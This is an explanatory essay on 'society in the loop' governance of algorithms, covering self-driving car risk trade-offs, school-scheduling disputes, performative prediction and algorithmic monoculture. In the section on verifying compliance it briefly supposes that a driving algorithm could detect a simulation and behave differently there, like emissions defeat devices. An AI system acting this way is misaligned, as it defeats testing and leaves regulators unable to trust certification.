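# Society-in-the-loop algorithms: self-driving cars, content feeds and the allocation of public resources

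## What does "society in the loop" mean?

Society in the loop (SITL) is a proposal for governing algorithms whose decisions affect large numbers of people with competing interests. The people affected would settle the trade-offs the algorithm makes, then monitor whether it keeps to them. Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist then at the MIT Media Lab, proposed the idea in 2016. It extends human in the loop (HITL), an older engineering arrangement in which a person supervises an automated system and can correct it.

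Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, built the case on three examples: an algorithm that controls millions of self-driving cars, news filters that influence the political beliefs of millions of citizens, and algorithms that allocate resources and labour across an entire economy. Rahwan asked what the equivalent of an aircraft's pilot or a military drone's operator would be for such systems. An engineer who monitored a car company's fleet and could stop it with a button would still have no standing to decide how much danger pedestrians should bear to make passengers safer, and nobody has consulted the pedestrians.

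### The human supervisor

Human-in-the-loop (HITL) comes from supervisory control, the branch of engineering concerned with people who oversee automatic machinery. With an autopilot, for example, the pilot enters a heading and an altitude. The computer repeatedly compares them with its instrument readings and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. The pilot monitors the readings throughout, changes the settings occasionally, and takes over when something goes wrong. The computer therefore runs a fast loop, and the pilot runs a slower one around it.

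An email spam filter also has people in the loop, though nobody watches it the way a pilot watches an autopilot. Users who mark a message as spam give the filter's learning algorithm a labelled example, which helps it sort later messages better. These users act mostly as teachers. Rahwan is more interested in humans as regulators, who keep a system's behaviour within bounds, and he gives them two jobs.

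A human in the loop has two jobs. One is to catch misbehaviour by the system. A credit-scoring system may reject an adult as too young because someone mistyped the applicant's age, which a clerk could spot from a photograph. A drone's vision system may mistake a civilian for a combatant, and the operator should then override it. The other job is to be accountable. A person who will bear the consequences of a mistake has a reason to prevent it, whether they are a drone operator acting within seconds or a programmer who spends years developing a car. Rahwan sees no alternative to human accountability until somebody finds a way to punish algorithms.

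People may do both jobs badly. Ito, who directed the Media Lab at the time, pointed to medicine and aviation, where humans have wrongly overruled machines often enough that in some cases it would make sense to remove the override. Ito also worried that a supervisor might come to trust the machine and simply let it run. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* argues that making another automated decision takes very little effort, while examining a disputed one takes a person's attention, so organisations use human review to preserve the appearance of responsibility. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, described keeping a human in the loop as fast becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, but doubted that it keeps accountability intact.

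Better training or more staff might resolve those complaints but not Rahwan's, which applies even to a flawless supervisor. Pilots can supervise autopilots on everyone's behalf because everyone on board wants the plane to land safely.

### What the supervisor cannot settle

An algorithm's objective function is the quantity that engineers build it to make as large or as small as possible. For an autopilot, this is roughly the distance from the set course, and for a spam filter, the number of messages that end up in the wrong folder. The function often relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. For example, clicks on the spam button can stand in for unwanted mail, and health spending for health need. Proxies can mislead, since a sick person who cannot get to a doctor spends little on health care despite needing it.

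Now suppose, as a much simplified illustration, that a fleet of self-driving cars has this objective function to minimise:

*w* × (risk to passengers) + (1 − *w*) × (risk to pedestrians)

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the cars give equal weight to risks to passengers and pedestrians. At 0.9, they would add up to nine units of risk to pedestrians to reduce the risk to passengers by one unit. Engineers can estimate both risks from crash records and simulations, but these data can't determine what *w* should be. A supervisor can check that the cars keep to the chosen weight, but has no special authority to choose it. In a real car, the weight is unlikely to appear as a single number. Rahwan expects it to emerge from many subtle design choices, so designers could easily set it without noticing.

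Rahwan therefore keeps HITL for narrow systems, whose goals people agree on, and proposes SITL for wide-reaching algorithms, whose decisions affect many people with competing interests, including people who do not use them. The boundary is not firm, because even a spam filter can become a political matter. Horne (2026), in *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political*, reported that Google would give qualifying political committees an easier route past Gmail's usual spam filtering from 8 September, less than two months before the US midterm elections. To qualify, committees have to verify themselves, meet security requirements and keep their spam rate below 0.3%. Campaigns want to reach voters and many voters want to be left alone, so setting that threshold means choosing between their interests.

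### Adding a social contract

Rahwan's formula is "SITL = HITL + Social Contract". In political philosophy, social contract theories hold that a government's power is legitimate because the governed have agreed to it, or would. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people need a sovereign because strangers cannot rely on each other's promises without an enforcer. *AgentCity* (2026), a paper on governing software agents, quotes his line "Covenants, without the sword, are but words". Hobbes gave this sovereign enormous power, but John Locke argued in 1689 that a government loses its claim to obedience if it violates the rights it exists to protect. For Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in 1762, a legitimate state had to follow the general will, meaning the interest that citizens have in common, which can differ from the sum of their private interests. John Rawls turned the contract into a thought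 experiment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that fair principles are the ones people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place in society they would occupy.

An algorithmic social contract is an agreement among affected groups about what an algorithm may do and who may gain or lose from it. Rahwan models it on the relation between a government and its citizens. Citizens leave the running of ministries to officials, but they express their expectations through elections, opinion polls, civil society and the press, judge the results, and can replace the people in charge. Public input under SITL would be similarly slow, more like comments on legislation than a vote each time a car approaches a crossing. Human supervisors would still handle the moment-to-moment work, which is why HITL stays in the formula.

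The comparison with the social contract is weak in one respect. Rahwan counts some algorithms as effective sovereigns whether or not a government operates them, but pedestrians who were never a car maker's customers cannot remove it the way voters can remove a government. He proposes government regulation and industry standards that represent what the public expects. The algorithmic contract therefore depends on the ordinary social contract, and where the state is weak or captured, it is hard to see who would enforce the terms.

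Society has to agree on two things that can be treated as settled in a human-in-the-loop (HITL) system. It must resolve trade-offs between values, such as security and privacy, or between different notions of fairness. It must also decide who benefits and who is harmed. This includes how passengers and pedestrians share the safety improvements from driverless cars, and how much collateral damage, if any, is acceptable in autonomous warfare. People may agree on a trade-off but not on who should benefit, as when a town accepts that street cameras are worth some loss of privacy but argues over which neighbourhoods get them.

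One way to try to settle disagreements over values is to adopt a rule from philosophy. Rahwan cites a proposal by the philosopher Derek Leben to program cars using Rawls's veil of ignorance. On this view, people who did not know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian in a crash would choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. But maximin considers only the worst-off person, so it would accept serious injuries to several people to make one person's still worse injury slightly milder. Many reasonable people would reject that tradeoff even behind the veil, so people would still disagree about which rule to use.

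### Three gaps

Rahwan did not think in 2017 that anyone could yet run such a contract, and named three gaps.

The first difficulty is stating values in a form that engineers can use. Lawyers and ethicists are good at recognising when a system violates a right, but a programmer can't implement "be fair" without a more precise definition. A lender could approve the same share of applicants from two groups, or it could make mistakes at the same low rate for each group. If the groups repay their loans at different rates, the lender generally cannot do both, so someone has to decide which meaning of "fair" applies. Surveys and voting methods might supply some answers, and Rahwan's online survey of crash dilemmas had already collected over 30 million decisions.

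Another difficulty is measuring externalities, the harms or benefits to people who took no part in a decision. If buyers prefer cars that protect their occupants above all, pedestrians face extra risk from purchases they had no say in. Analysts may struggle to quantify that risk when the harm comes at the end of a long causal chain, or when the code is opaque. Even after they quantify it, people still have to bargain over it. Rahwan compares this to setting a speed limit. A limit of zero would end road accidents but make driving useless, so regulators look for a balance the public will accept, and adjust it as they learn. A driving algorithm involves far more design choices than a speed limit, and if it goes on learning, its balance can drift from the one its programmers intended.

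The last gap is verifying compliance. Engineers cannot always describe what their systems do in terms that an ethicist or a lawyer could check against a standard. Publishing the source code is of limited help, because discrimination often arises from the combination of code and data. Rahwan would have outsiders judge an algorithm by its behavior, as courts judge people. But car makers have used "defeat devices", which interfere with emissions controls on the road although the vehicle passes its official test. A driving algorithm might similarly detect a simulation from its unusually high number of ethical dilemmas and behave differently there. Certifying the cars before launch would therefore not be enough, and somebody would have to keep monitoring them in traffic.

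All of this requires a lot of the public, and Rahwan takes up an old objection from the American journalist Walter Lippmann, who argued in the 1920s that no layperson can be informed enough to decide every question of policy. Lippmann saw public opinion as a check on the use of power, aided by experts who disagree openly. Rahwan grants much of this but replies that experts cannot dictate what a society should value. The public would supply the values, and experts would work out how to serve them. This division of labour is sensible, but the two roles overlap. People can hardly say how much risk to pedestrians they would accept until they know what each reduction would mean giving up, and they need experts to tell them that. A technology can also change the standards by which its users later judge it, as smartphones did when they changed what people expect of privacy.

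### From a blog post to a field's vocabulary

The phrase first reached a wider audience through a June 2016 blog post by Ito, who credited Rahwan with it. Rahwan and two colleagues had just published a study in *Science* on what people want self-driving cars to do in a crash. Ito's own example was the courtroom. At a meeting on AI, some participants had suggested letting machines set bail and grant parole. A philosopher and several members of the clergy answered that society needs its judges to be human, and that this matters even more than getting the "correct" answer. Ito thought people might accept a machine that the public had trained and could audit. He also asked whether a public with enough say over self-driving cars might take responsibility for the damage they cause, which would relieve manufacturers of a liability problem. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the reason for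 having an accountable human at all, because when responsibility for a crash is spread across the public, no particular person has much reason to prevent it.

Rahwan's essay followed on 12 August 2016, and the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* published his full paper a year later. Ito had written mainly about a public that trains a machine and comes to trust it, but by then Rahwan was writing about groups with opposed interests that have to negotiate an agreement and enforce it.

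In 2026 writers use the phrase more loosely. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, makes "society-in-the-loop" the widest of four levels of design, above the individual human, the organisation and the "ecosystem" of connected systems. This level covers laws, culture, public trust, education and anything else social that a designer ought to consider. The list is reasonable, but a company could consider everything on it without giving the people affected any power over the result.

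Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026) criticize the original idea in *From Efficiency to Deliberation*. They write that SITL often assumes a single, coherent society with shared values, that it may simply reflect existing power structures, and that in practice it tends to gather people's input without letting them continue to argue. The first criticism is only partly fair to Rahwan, who starts from conflicting interests, though his talk of a "general will" does suggest shared values. The criticism about input is harder to answer, because surveys record people's disagreements without giving them a way to work through them.

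Their alternative is "democracy in the loop", in which small groups of citizens deliberate and repeatedly adjust the system. They tried a version in four workshops in 2024, in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin, with about 70 people in total. Participants had to agree on each question before a facilitator put it to a chatbot, which led them to debate what they wanted to know. The evidence consists of field notes and facilitators' recollections, and no public decision depended on the outcome. The workshops suggest that people will argue productively over an AI system's answers, but they did not test whether such deliberation could bind the operator of a car fleet.

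Other researchers have returned to the problem of combining preferences. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns many people's conflicting preferences into one outcome. Researchers can then test the system against the formal criteria that social choice theorists already apply to voting rules. The paper presents its framework as a first step towards "collective control of AI", a term that means much the same as Rahwan's "society in the loop", but it expresses the bargaining mathematically.

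## How does a wide-reaching algorithm differ from a narrow one?

In 2017 Boston's public schools gave a team of MIT researchers two scheduling problems. The team first planned school bus routes, which saved the district millions of dollars. It then planned school start times, but the district dropped that plan within weeks because parents protested. The two jobs used similar data and mathematics and affected many of the same families, so something other than technique or scale must explain why only the second became a political crisis.

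### Boston's buses and Boston's bells

The district bused about 25,000 students to more than 220 schools, and ten employees spent thousands of hours drawing the routes by hand. Some students needed a wheelchair lift or a pick-up at their door, and students who had fought each other needed separate buses. According to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019), the MIT algorithm took 30 minutes to produce a plan for the whole city that was 20% more efficient than the manual one. The district cut 50 buses, drove a million fewer miles that year, and put the $5 million it saved into classrooms. Bus rides and walks to the stop did not get longer. The employees stayed on to correct the routes, which makes this a conventional human-in-the-loop (HITL) system.

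Start times were harder to set. A bus can serve several schools in a morning only if they open at different hours, so Boston spread its schools between 7:15 and 9:30, and some students always had bad start times. Most high schools opened early, although medical research links early starts to poor sleep and worse learning in teenagers. About 30% of black students started before 8:00, compared with 10% of white students. The MIT plan would have cut the share of teenagers with early starts from 74% to 6%. It would also have given about 54% of students in each major racial group a start between 8:00 and 9:00, the slot most parents wanted.

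To achieve this, the plan changed 84% of start times. Some elementary schools moved from 9:30 to 7:15, and parents with children at different schools faced as many as three bus schedules. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, described the reaction in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and parents came to a school committee meeting with signs reading "Families over algorithms". The district had consulted about 10,000 students, relatives and staff, but it had not shown them clearly how their schedules might change. It withdrew the plan two weeks after the committee unanimously approved it, giving up as much as $15 million in further savings.

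In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito admitted that he had changed his mind. During the protests he had co-signed a newspaper article that blamed the city's political process for the plan. A month later the MIT researchers showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of them white, in a school system where white families make up about 15%. Ito concluded that the plan had been better for most people, and that parents would have agreed if they had understood what the algorithm was optimising for. He wanted the city to let residents debate the priorities first, using a tool that showed how giving one goal more weight affects the others. The *Boston Globe* built such a simulation after the plan had been abandoned.

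Ito's account explains the loudest protesters better than the rest. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and a civil rights lawyers' group also opposed the plan, arguing that poorer households have less flexibility to rearrange their days. Someone who cannot leave work when school ends at 1:30 may understand the trade-off and still reject it. Goodman wrote that too many families might have found the change unacceptable however well the district explained it.

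### Goals that people dispute

The bus-routing algorithm was a narrow system in Rahwan's terms. Nearly everyone could accept its objective function, which was to use fewer buses without any child riding for more than an hour. Drivers may have had reservations about losing 50 buses, but families lost nothing.

The start times had no such objective. The team had to weigh the bus budget against teenagers' sleep, young children's journeys home in the dark, special education and racial equity. Most families also wanted to keep their routine, but the plan gave that little weight. Goodman points out that the team could easily have run the model again with more weight on stability, though the result would have been less equitable. More computing could not have settled that choice, just as it cannot settle how a self-driving car should balance the safety of passengers and pedestrians.

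San Francisco later tried something closer to what Ito wanted. Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, who had been doctoral students on the Boston team, worked there with Zhen Lian of Yale. Their paper, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, describes a deliberately simpler model that could produce a schedule in seconds instead of half an hour. It was less accurate about bus costs, but school officials could tick boxes in a spreadsheet to set their own constraints, see the remaining options, and try again without waiting for the researchers. In 2021 the city changed the hours of all 133 schools and saved more than $5 million a year on transport.

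The change survived, and the researchers credit the interactive method. Other things helped too. UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, reports that California had passed a law requiring later starts and that the pandemic had already closed the classrooms, so families had less of a routine to defend. The families did not have the officials' spreadsheet. *Surprise?* (2023), a student poster on the follow-up survey, gives families' average satisfaction as 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, with Asian families averaging 3.41 and African American families 2.98, just below neutral. San Francisco found a compromise that people would tolerate, which is probably the most that an algorithm with contested goals can achieve.

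### Predictions that change the population

A school schedule is a single decision that people can read and argue about before it takes effect. A credit model or a feed makes millions of decisions, and each affects the behaviour the system later learns from. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues described this feedback mathematically in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

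Machine learning normally ignores this. An engineer picks the model settings, written *θ*, that give the smallest average error over a fixed population *D*:

ordinary risk(*θ*) = average of loss(*Z*; *θ*), for cases *Z* drawn from *D*

Each case *Z* is a person's characteristics together with what happened to them, and the loss measures how wrong the model was about that person. Perdomo and colleagues replace *D* with *D*(*θ*), the population that results once the model is in use:

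performative risk(*θ*) = average of loss(*Z*; *θ*), for cases *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

The settings now appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the people about whom the model makes them.

Perdomo and colleagues work through an example with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic can describe loans. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of risky and safe borrowers. If it forecast a 50% chance of default for everyone and charged them all the same interest rate, 70% of the risky borrowers and 30% of the safe ones would default. Now suppose the bank sets interest rates by its forecasts, and each percentage point a forecast is above or below 50% moves the true default rate a fifth of a point in the same direction. If the bank forecasts 70% for the risky group, 74% of them will default. If it then retrains its model on those results, it will forecast 74%, and 74.8% will default.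 After a few more rounds, the forecast settles at 75%, which matches the actual default rate.

Perdomo and colleagues call this *performative stability*, meaning that retraining the model on the data it has produced gives back the same model. An auditor who compared the bank's forecasts with its records would find the forecasts perfectly accurate, even though five of every hundred risky borrowers defaulted because of the forecast. To discover this effect, the auditor would need to know what happens under a different model, and the bank's records do not contain that information.

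Another model has a lower performative risk than the stable one. If the loss is the squared error, the bank does best by forecasting a default rate of 83% for the risky group, of whom about 77% then default. The forecast is too pessimistic, but the average loss falls slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183, because the group's behaviour is now easier to predict. A real bank cares more about profit than accuracy, and would be unlikely to ruin customers to improve its forecasts. But the example shows that an operator can reduce its errors either by *learning* what people are like or by *steering* them towards more predictable behaviour.

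Retraining settles down only under certain conditions, and Perdomo and colleagues proved that *ε* < *γ*/*β* is enough. *ε* is how far the population shifts when the settings change, *γ* is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and *β* is how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. Roughly, people must not respond too strongly to the model. If they do, retraining may never settle, because each version changes the population that the next one is trained on.

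Feedback can also make a prediction defeat itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, contrast video recommendations, which can come true because the platform displays them prominently, with traffic forecasts. If an app shows a road as clear, drivers fill it. Economists noticed this problem long before computer scientists did. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would upset the economy it described. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that if the outcome responds smoothly to the forecast, at least one forecast will still be right after publication. Their argument doesn't establish that the resulting outcome will be good.

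A recent field experiment on a large short-video platform showed the feedback. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign meant to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest, but only for a randomly chosen group of users. Their late-night use went up by 14.75%, and their total use by 2.18% during the campaign week. The increase lasted for weeks after the platform removed the boost.

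Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The campaign provided that evidence, and the system then recommended more celebrity content. Because the platform assigned users at random, the campaign clearly caused the rise in use. The explanation is less certain because it rests on patterns in the platform's logs, but it fits the fact that the effect outlasted the videos. Any attempt to put public values into a feed risks a similar result. Few would dispute the campaign's goal, but the system used viewers' responses to predict what would keep them watching.

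### Power over participants

Some operators can change people's behaviour a great deal and others hardly at all. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure the difference. They define an operator's performative power as the largest average change that it could cause in its participants by changing its algorithm:

*P* = the largest value, over all actions *f* in *F*, of the average over participants *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*(*u*, *f*))]

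*F* is the set of actions open to the operator, such as all the ranking rules it could adopt. The data *z*(*u*) describe participant *u*'s current situation, and *z*(*u*, *f*) describe the same participant's situation if the operator took action *f*. The function dist measures the distance between these two descriptions, and E averages over chance.

For a feed, the participants could be viewers and the data the minutes they spend each day on one type of video, such as radical content. Suppose that under a new ranking rule one viewer would watch 20 minutes more, another 10 minutes less, and a third the same amount. The average change is 10 minutes, because the distance ignores direction, so the rise and the fall do not cancel. The feed's performative power is the highest such average that any available rule could produce. One could instead treat the video makers as participants and measure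 how much they would change the length or style of their videos to suit a new rule. A feed might have little power over its viewers but a lot over video makers whose income depends on it.

In a theoretical market, Hardt and colleagues found that a monopoly has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person. Competition reduces that power, and two firms with interchangeable services can end up with none. Hardt and colleagues also proved that a firm's performative power limits what it can gain by steering people's behaviour. A firm without this power can do no better than learn from the data it has. The lack of competition helps to explain why the Boston schedule provoked so much anger, although the algorithm learned nothing from anyone's behaviour. A family that cannot afford a private school has nowhere else to go, so the district could move its mornings by two hours.

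Researchers can't test every possible ranking rule, but each one they do test gives a minimum for the operator's power. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, found such a minimum for Google's search engine without Google's help. More than 80 volunteers installed a browser extension that secretly reordered some of their results at random, and over five months it recorded about 57,000 searches. The top result lost 42% of its clicks when the extension moved it down one place, and more than half when it moved it down two. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the loss averaged 66% on searches where such elements normally appear.

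The figures matter because in 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison services and promoting its own, a ruling the EU's highest court upheld in 2024. However, there were few volunteers, and changing what someone clicks is a much smaller effect than changing a belief or a vote. High performative power also doesn't prove abuse. People click on the top result partly because they trust the ranking, so a search engine that ranks results honestly could score as high as one that manipulates them. A regulator can use the measure to estimate how much damage an operator could do if its incentives changed.

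### Errors that everyone shares

An operator can also gain reach by selling its algorithm to many organisations that would otherwise decide separately. Researchers call the result *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. If many cars run the same driving software, one fault can stop them all at once.

If ten agencies that offer help each wrongly refuse 10% of eligible applicants, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse a given eligible applicant is 0.1 multiplied by itself ten times, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and data, they make the same mistakes, and the chance is one in ten. Each agency has the same error rate in both cases, so an audit of any single agency would show no difference.

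The total number of wrongful refusals is also the same, about a million if a million eligible people each apply to all ten agencies. With independent errors, about 65% of the applicants would receive at least one wrongful refusal, but almost everyone would get help from at least one agency. With a shared model, all ten agencies would refuse the same 100,000 people and accept the other 900,000. Real agencies fall between these two cases, because human caseworkers who apply the same rules to the same documents will also share some errors.

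Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, measured how far one vendor's hiring recommendations depart from independence. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play online games and used the results to decide whether to recommend them to employers. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than chance would produce. The researchers also reran the vendor's models to see how each person would have done elsewhere. They calculated that an applicant would need to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. In an earlier study, other researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, and the rejections were close to what independent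 decisions would produce.

This is good evidence that a shared vendor makes rejections cluster, but the data cannot show how many rejections were mistakes. Most applicants applied only once, so the 4% comes from an unusually persistent minority. The monoculture also did not shut anyone out completely, because at least one model would have recommended each applicant if they had known where to apply.

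In the original theory, a shared algorithm can harm employers as well as applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can lower the average quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces. Suppose two firms hire one after the other. If they share a ranking, the second firm gets the runner-up on the first firm's list, and both overlook anyone the algorithm underrates. With separate rankings, the second firm assesses the remaining candidates independently and may spot someone the first firm missed. Each firm may still prefer the more accurate algorithm, so the market can end up in a monoculture that leaves everyone worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that this can happen in many standard models, but not that it always does.

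Raghavan has since argued that critics overstate the danger to applicants. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. Someone whom every firm ranks second can still end up without a job. In their example, two firms choose among three candidates at random, and each candidate has a one in three chance of getting no job either way. They also think that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and correct.

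Whether this argument applies to the ten agencies depends on what they hand out. If each has a fixed number of flats, wrongly refusing one family frees a home for another, so the shared model changes who goes without but not how many. If they pay a benefit to everyone who qualifies, nobody else gains when an agency refuses an eligible person, and the shared model leaves far more people with no help. Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms lead to more people being hired if firms take everyone above a set score. They set that case aside because it implies extra jobs, which is a reasonable ground for excluding it in a labour market but not for a legal entitlement.

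Other theoretical work also finds that the overall loss is modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the total welfare a hiring market can lose in this way, and finds no grave risk in the markets it models. Even a small total loss can fall unevenly. In *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025), more agreement between rankings makes the market more efficient, but inequality can grow if the rankings agree more about one group than about another. Buying from different vendors may not help much, because their products may share a component. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites evidence that systems built on the same pre-trained model tend to fail the same people.

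### Is there a sharp line?

Rahwan places the boundary where a system's input and output are both "very broad", but breadth alone cannot separate wide-reaching algorithms from narrow ones. Boston's two plans covered the same city, yet only one set families against each other. A spam filter used by billions of people takes in more data and affects more people than any school timetable.

Such a filter also has some other features of a wide-reaching algorithm. Spammers rewrite their messages to get past it, so the filter changes the mail it learns from. It has considerable power over people who never chose it, because a small business cannot move its customers to another email provider. If the filter wrongly classes the business's newsletter as spam, every customer who uses that provider may miss it. Political campaigns even dispute the filter's goal, as Google's new rules for them show.

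A spam filter is closer to a narrow system for most of its users because they broadly agree about what they want from it and can easily undo its mistakes. They can open the spam folder, find the missing message and correct the filter with a click, but the sender can't. The same filter can therefore be narrow for readers and wide-reaching for senders, and a supervisor who listens only to readers' complaints will hear little about the harm to senders.

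## How does a self-driving car divide risk among people on the road?

A self-driving car serves its passengers but also affects people who never chose to use it. The software that picks its path can sometimes make a passenger safer only by putting a cyclist at more risk.

Goodall (2014) pointed out in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* that driving at a reasonable speed involves some risk even with perfect sensors and hardware that never fails, because nobody can predict exactly what other road users will do. Better technology therefore will not remove the need for the car, or its programmer in advance, to decide how much risk to accept and who should bear it.

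### Choosing a path

Engineers call the software that does this a trajectory planner. A trajectory is a path with timings: it specifies where the car will be at each moment over the next few seconds. In a conventional design, the car repeats five steps continually as it drives:

1. It detects the road users around it and estimates their positions and speeds.
2. It predicts where each of them may go, usually as a range of possible positions with a probability for each.
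3. It generates many candidate trajectories for itself.
4. It scores each candidate with a cost function, which is the planner's objective function.
5. It follows the candidate with the lowest cost for a moment, then starts again with fresh sensor readings.

A self-driving car has to act on uncertain information. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) imagines a car that must decide whether to change lanes. It estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear.

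Planners can combine such figures by calculating *risk*, the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The cost function then multiplies each person's risk by a weight and adds the costs of delay and discomfort:

cost(path) = sum over people *i* of [*w*(*i*) × *p*(*i*) × *H*(*i*)] + delay + discomfort

For each person *i*, *p* is the probability of a collision on a given path, *H* is the harm that person would suffer, and *w* is the weight the planner gives that harm. If *w* is zero for everyone outside the car, the planner protects only the car's passengers.

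In a Google patent that Goodall describes, a car calculates the penalty for each risk by multiplying its magnitude by its probability. In the example, the car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic light, and it could move into the left lane for a better view. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, so its penalty is 1. Losing the view from the car's present position also has a penalty of 1, because its magnitude is only 10 but its probability is 10%. If the car was about to turn right, disrupting that plan adds a penalty of 50, more than seven times the combined penalty for the example's four collision risks. Goodall stresses that these are only example figures, but with figures like these, a preference about the route would determine how much risk the car takes.

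### Passing a cyclist

Suppose a car with one occupant comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road. On path A, the car stays in its lane and passes close to the cyclist. On path B, it moves well into the oncoming lane, where it might meet another vehicle. On path C, it moves over part of the way. The table gives invented risks for each path, in severe injuries per million passes.

| Path | Cyclist | Occupant | Total | Higher of the two |
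|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (close) | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| B (wide) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| C (between) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

A planner that protects the occupant picks A. One that helps whoever is worst off picks B, because nobody's risk is then above 2.5. One that minimises total risk picks C. All three planners could have the same sensors and make the same predictions.

Weights can express the same choice. If the occupant's risk has weight *w* and the cyclist's has weight 1 − *w*, the weighted risk is 4 − 3.5*w* for path A, 2.5 for B and 3 − 2*w* for C. The planner picks A if *w* is above two-thirds, C if it is between a quarter and two-thirds, and B if it is below a quarter. Raising *w* from 0.3 to 0.6 would therefore leave this manoeuvre unchanged, but raising it from 0.65 to 0.7 would move the car closer to the cyclist.

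The car could also stay behind the cyclist until the other lane is clear. That would avoid nearly all the risk but delay the passenger. The weight the car's software gives to delay therefore affects the cyclist's safety as well as the passenger's convenience.

### Lane positions and trolley problems

Public debate about self-driving cars has mostly concerned a rarer choice, in which a car must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and kill its passenger. This is a version of the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In that problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

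Goodall objects that such cases offer only two options, both with certain outcomes, and that most drivers will never face one. But every car has to choose its lane position, its following distance and how much room to give pedestrians. Each choice carries a small risk, and once these choices are written into software, any imbalance in who bears that risk leads to actual crashes.

Goodall's example is another Google patent, from 2014, in which a car driving between a large truck and a small car moves away from the truck and towards the small car. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, and none of them agreed to the exchange. Goodall assumed that the purpose was to maximise overall safety, but *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* describes the patent as minimising the passengers' risk and neglecting vulnerable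 people outside. The same manoeuvre could serve either goal, so an observer on the road could not tell which one the engineers had chosen.

The idea of a *statistical* trolley dilemma comes from *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019). A single pass almost always ends safely, but if cars repeat the same manoeuvre millions of times, some collisions are unavoidable. In the cyclist example, a billion passes by a fleet would severely injure 4,000 cyclists and 500 occupants on path A, or 3,000 cyclists and 1,000 occupants on path C. Whoever chose the path would be choosing roughly how many people in each group were injured, though nobody could say in advance who they would be.

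Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argued that the original dilemmas have a simple answer, because braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how tyres grip and how little the car can know. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejected four arguments for ignoring the dilemmas, including the argument that they will not happen. The dilemmas are also useful for finding faults in a rule. Goodall notes that if a car built to minimise harm had to hit one of two motorcyclists, it would always hit the one wearing a helmet. Even if Davnall is right about emergencies, a rule to brake does not determine how much room a car should give a cyclist in normal driving.

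A European Commission expert group took a similar view in 2020. Its report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, treats dilemmas as a limiting case of everyday risk management. It suggests that regulators could require cars to give cyclists more space if cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of harm for the time they spend on the road. Total harm to other groups must not rise above its current level. That condition could rule out path B, depending on how much risk human drivers now accept for themselves when they overtake.

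### Leben's rule for the worst-off

Derek Leben's *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) proposes using Rawls's veil of ignorance to decide what a car should do in a crash. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each possible action. It then applies the maximin rule, picking the action whose lowest chance of survival is highest. If two actions tie, it compares their next-lowest chances, and if all the chances tie, it chooses at random.

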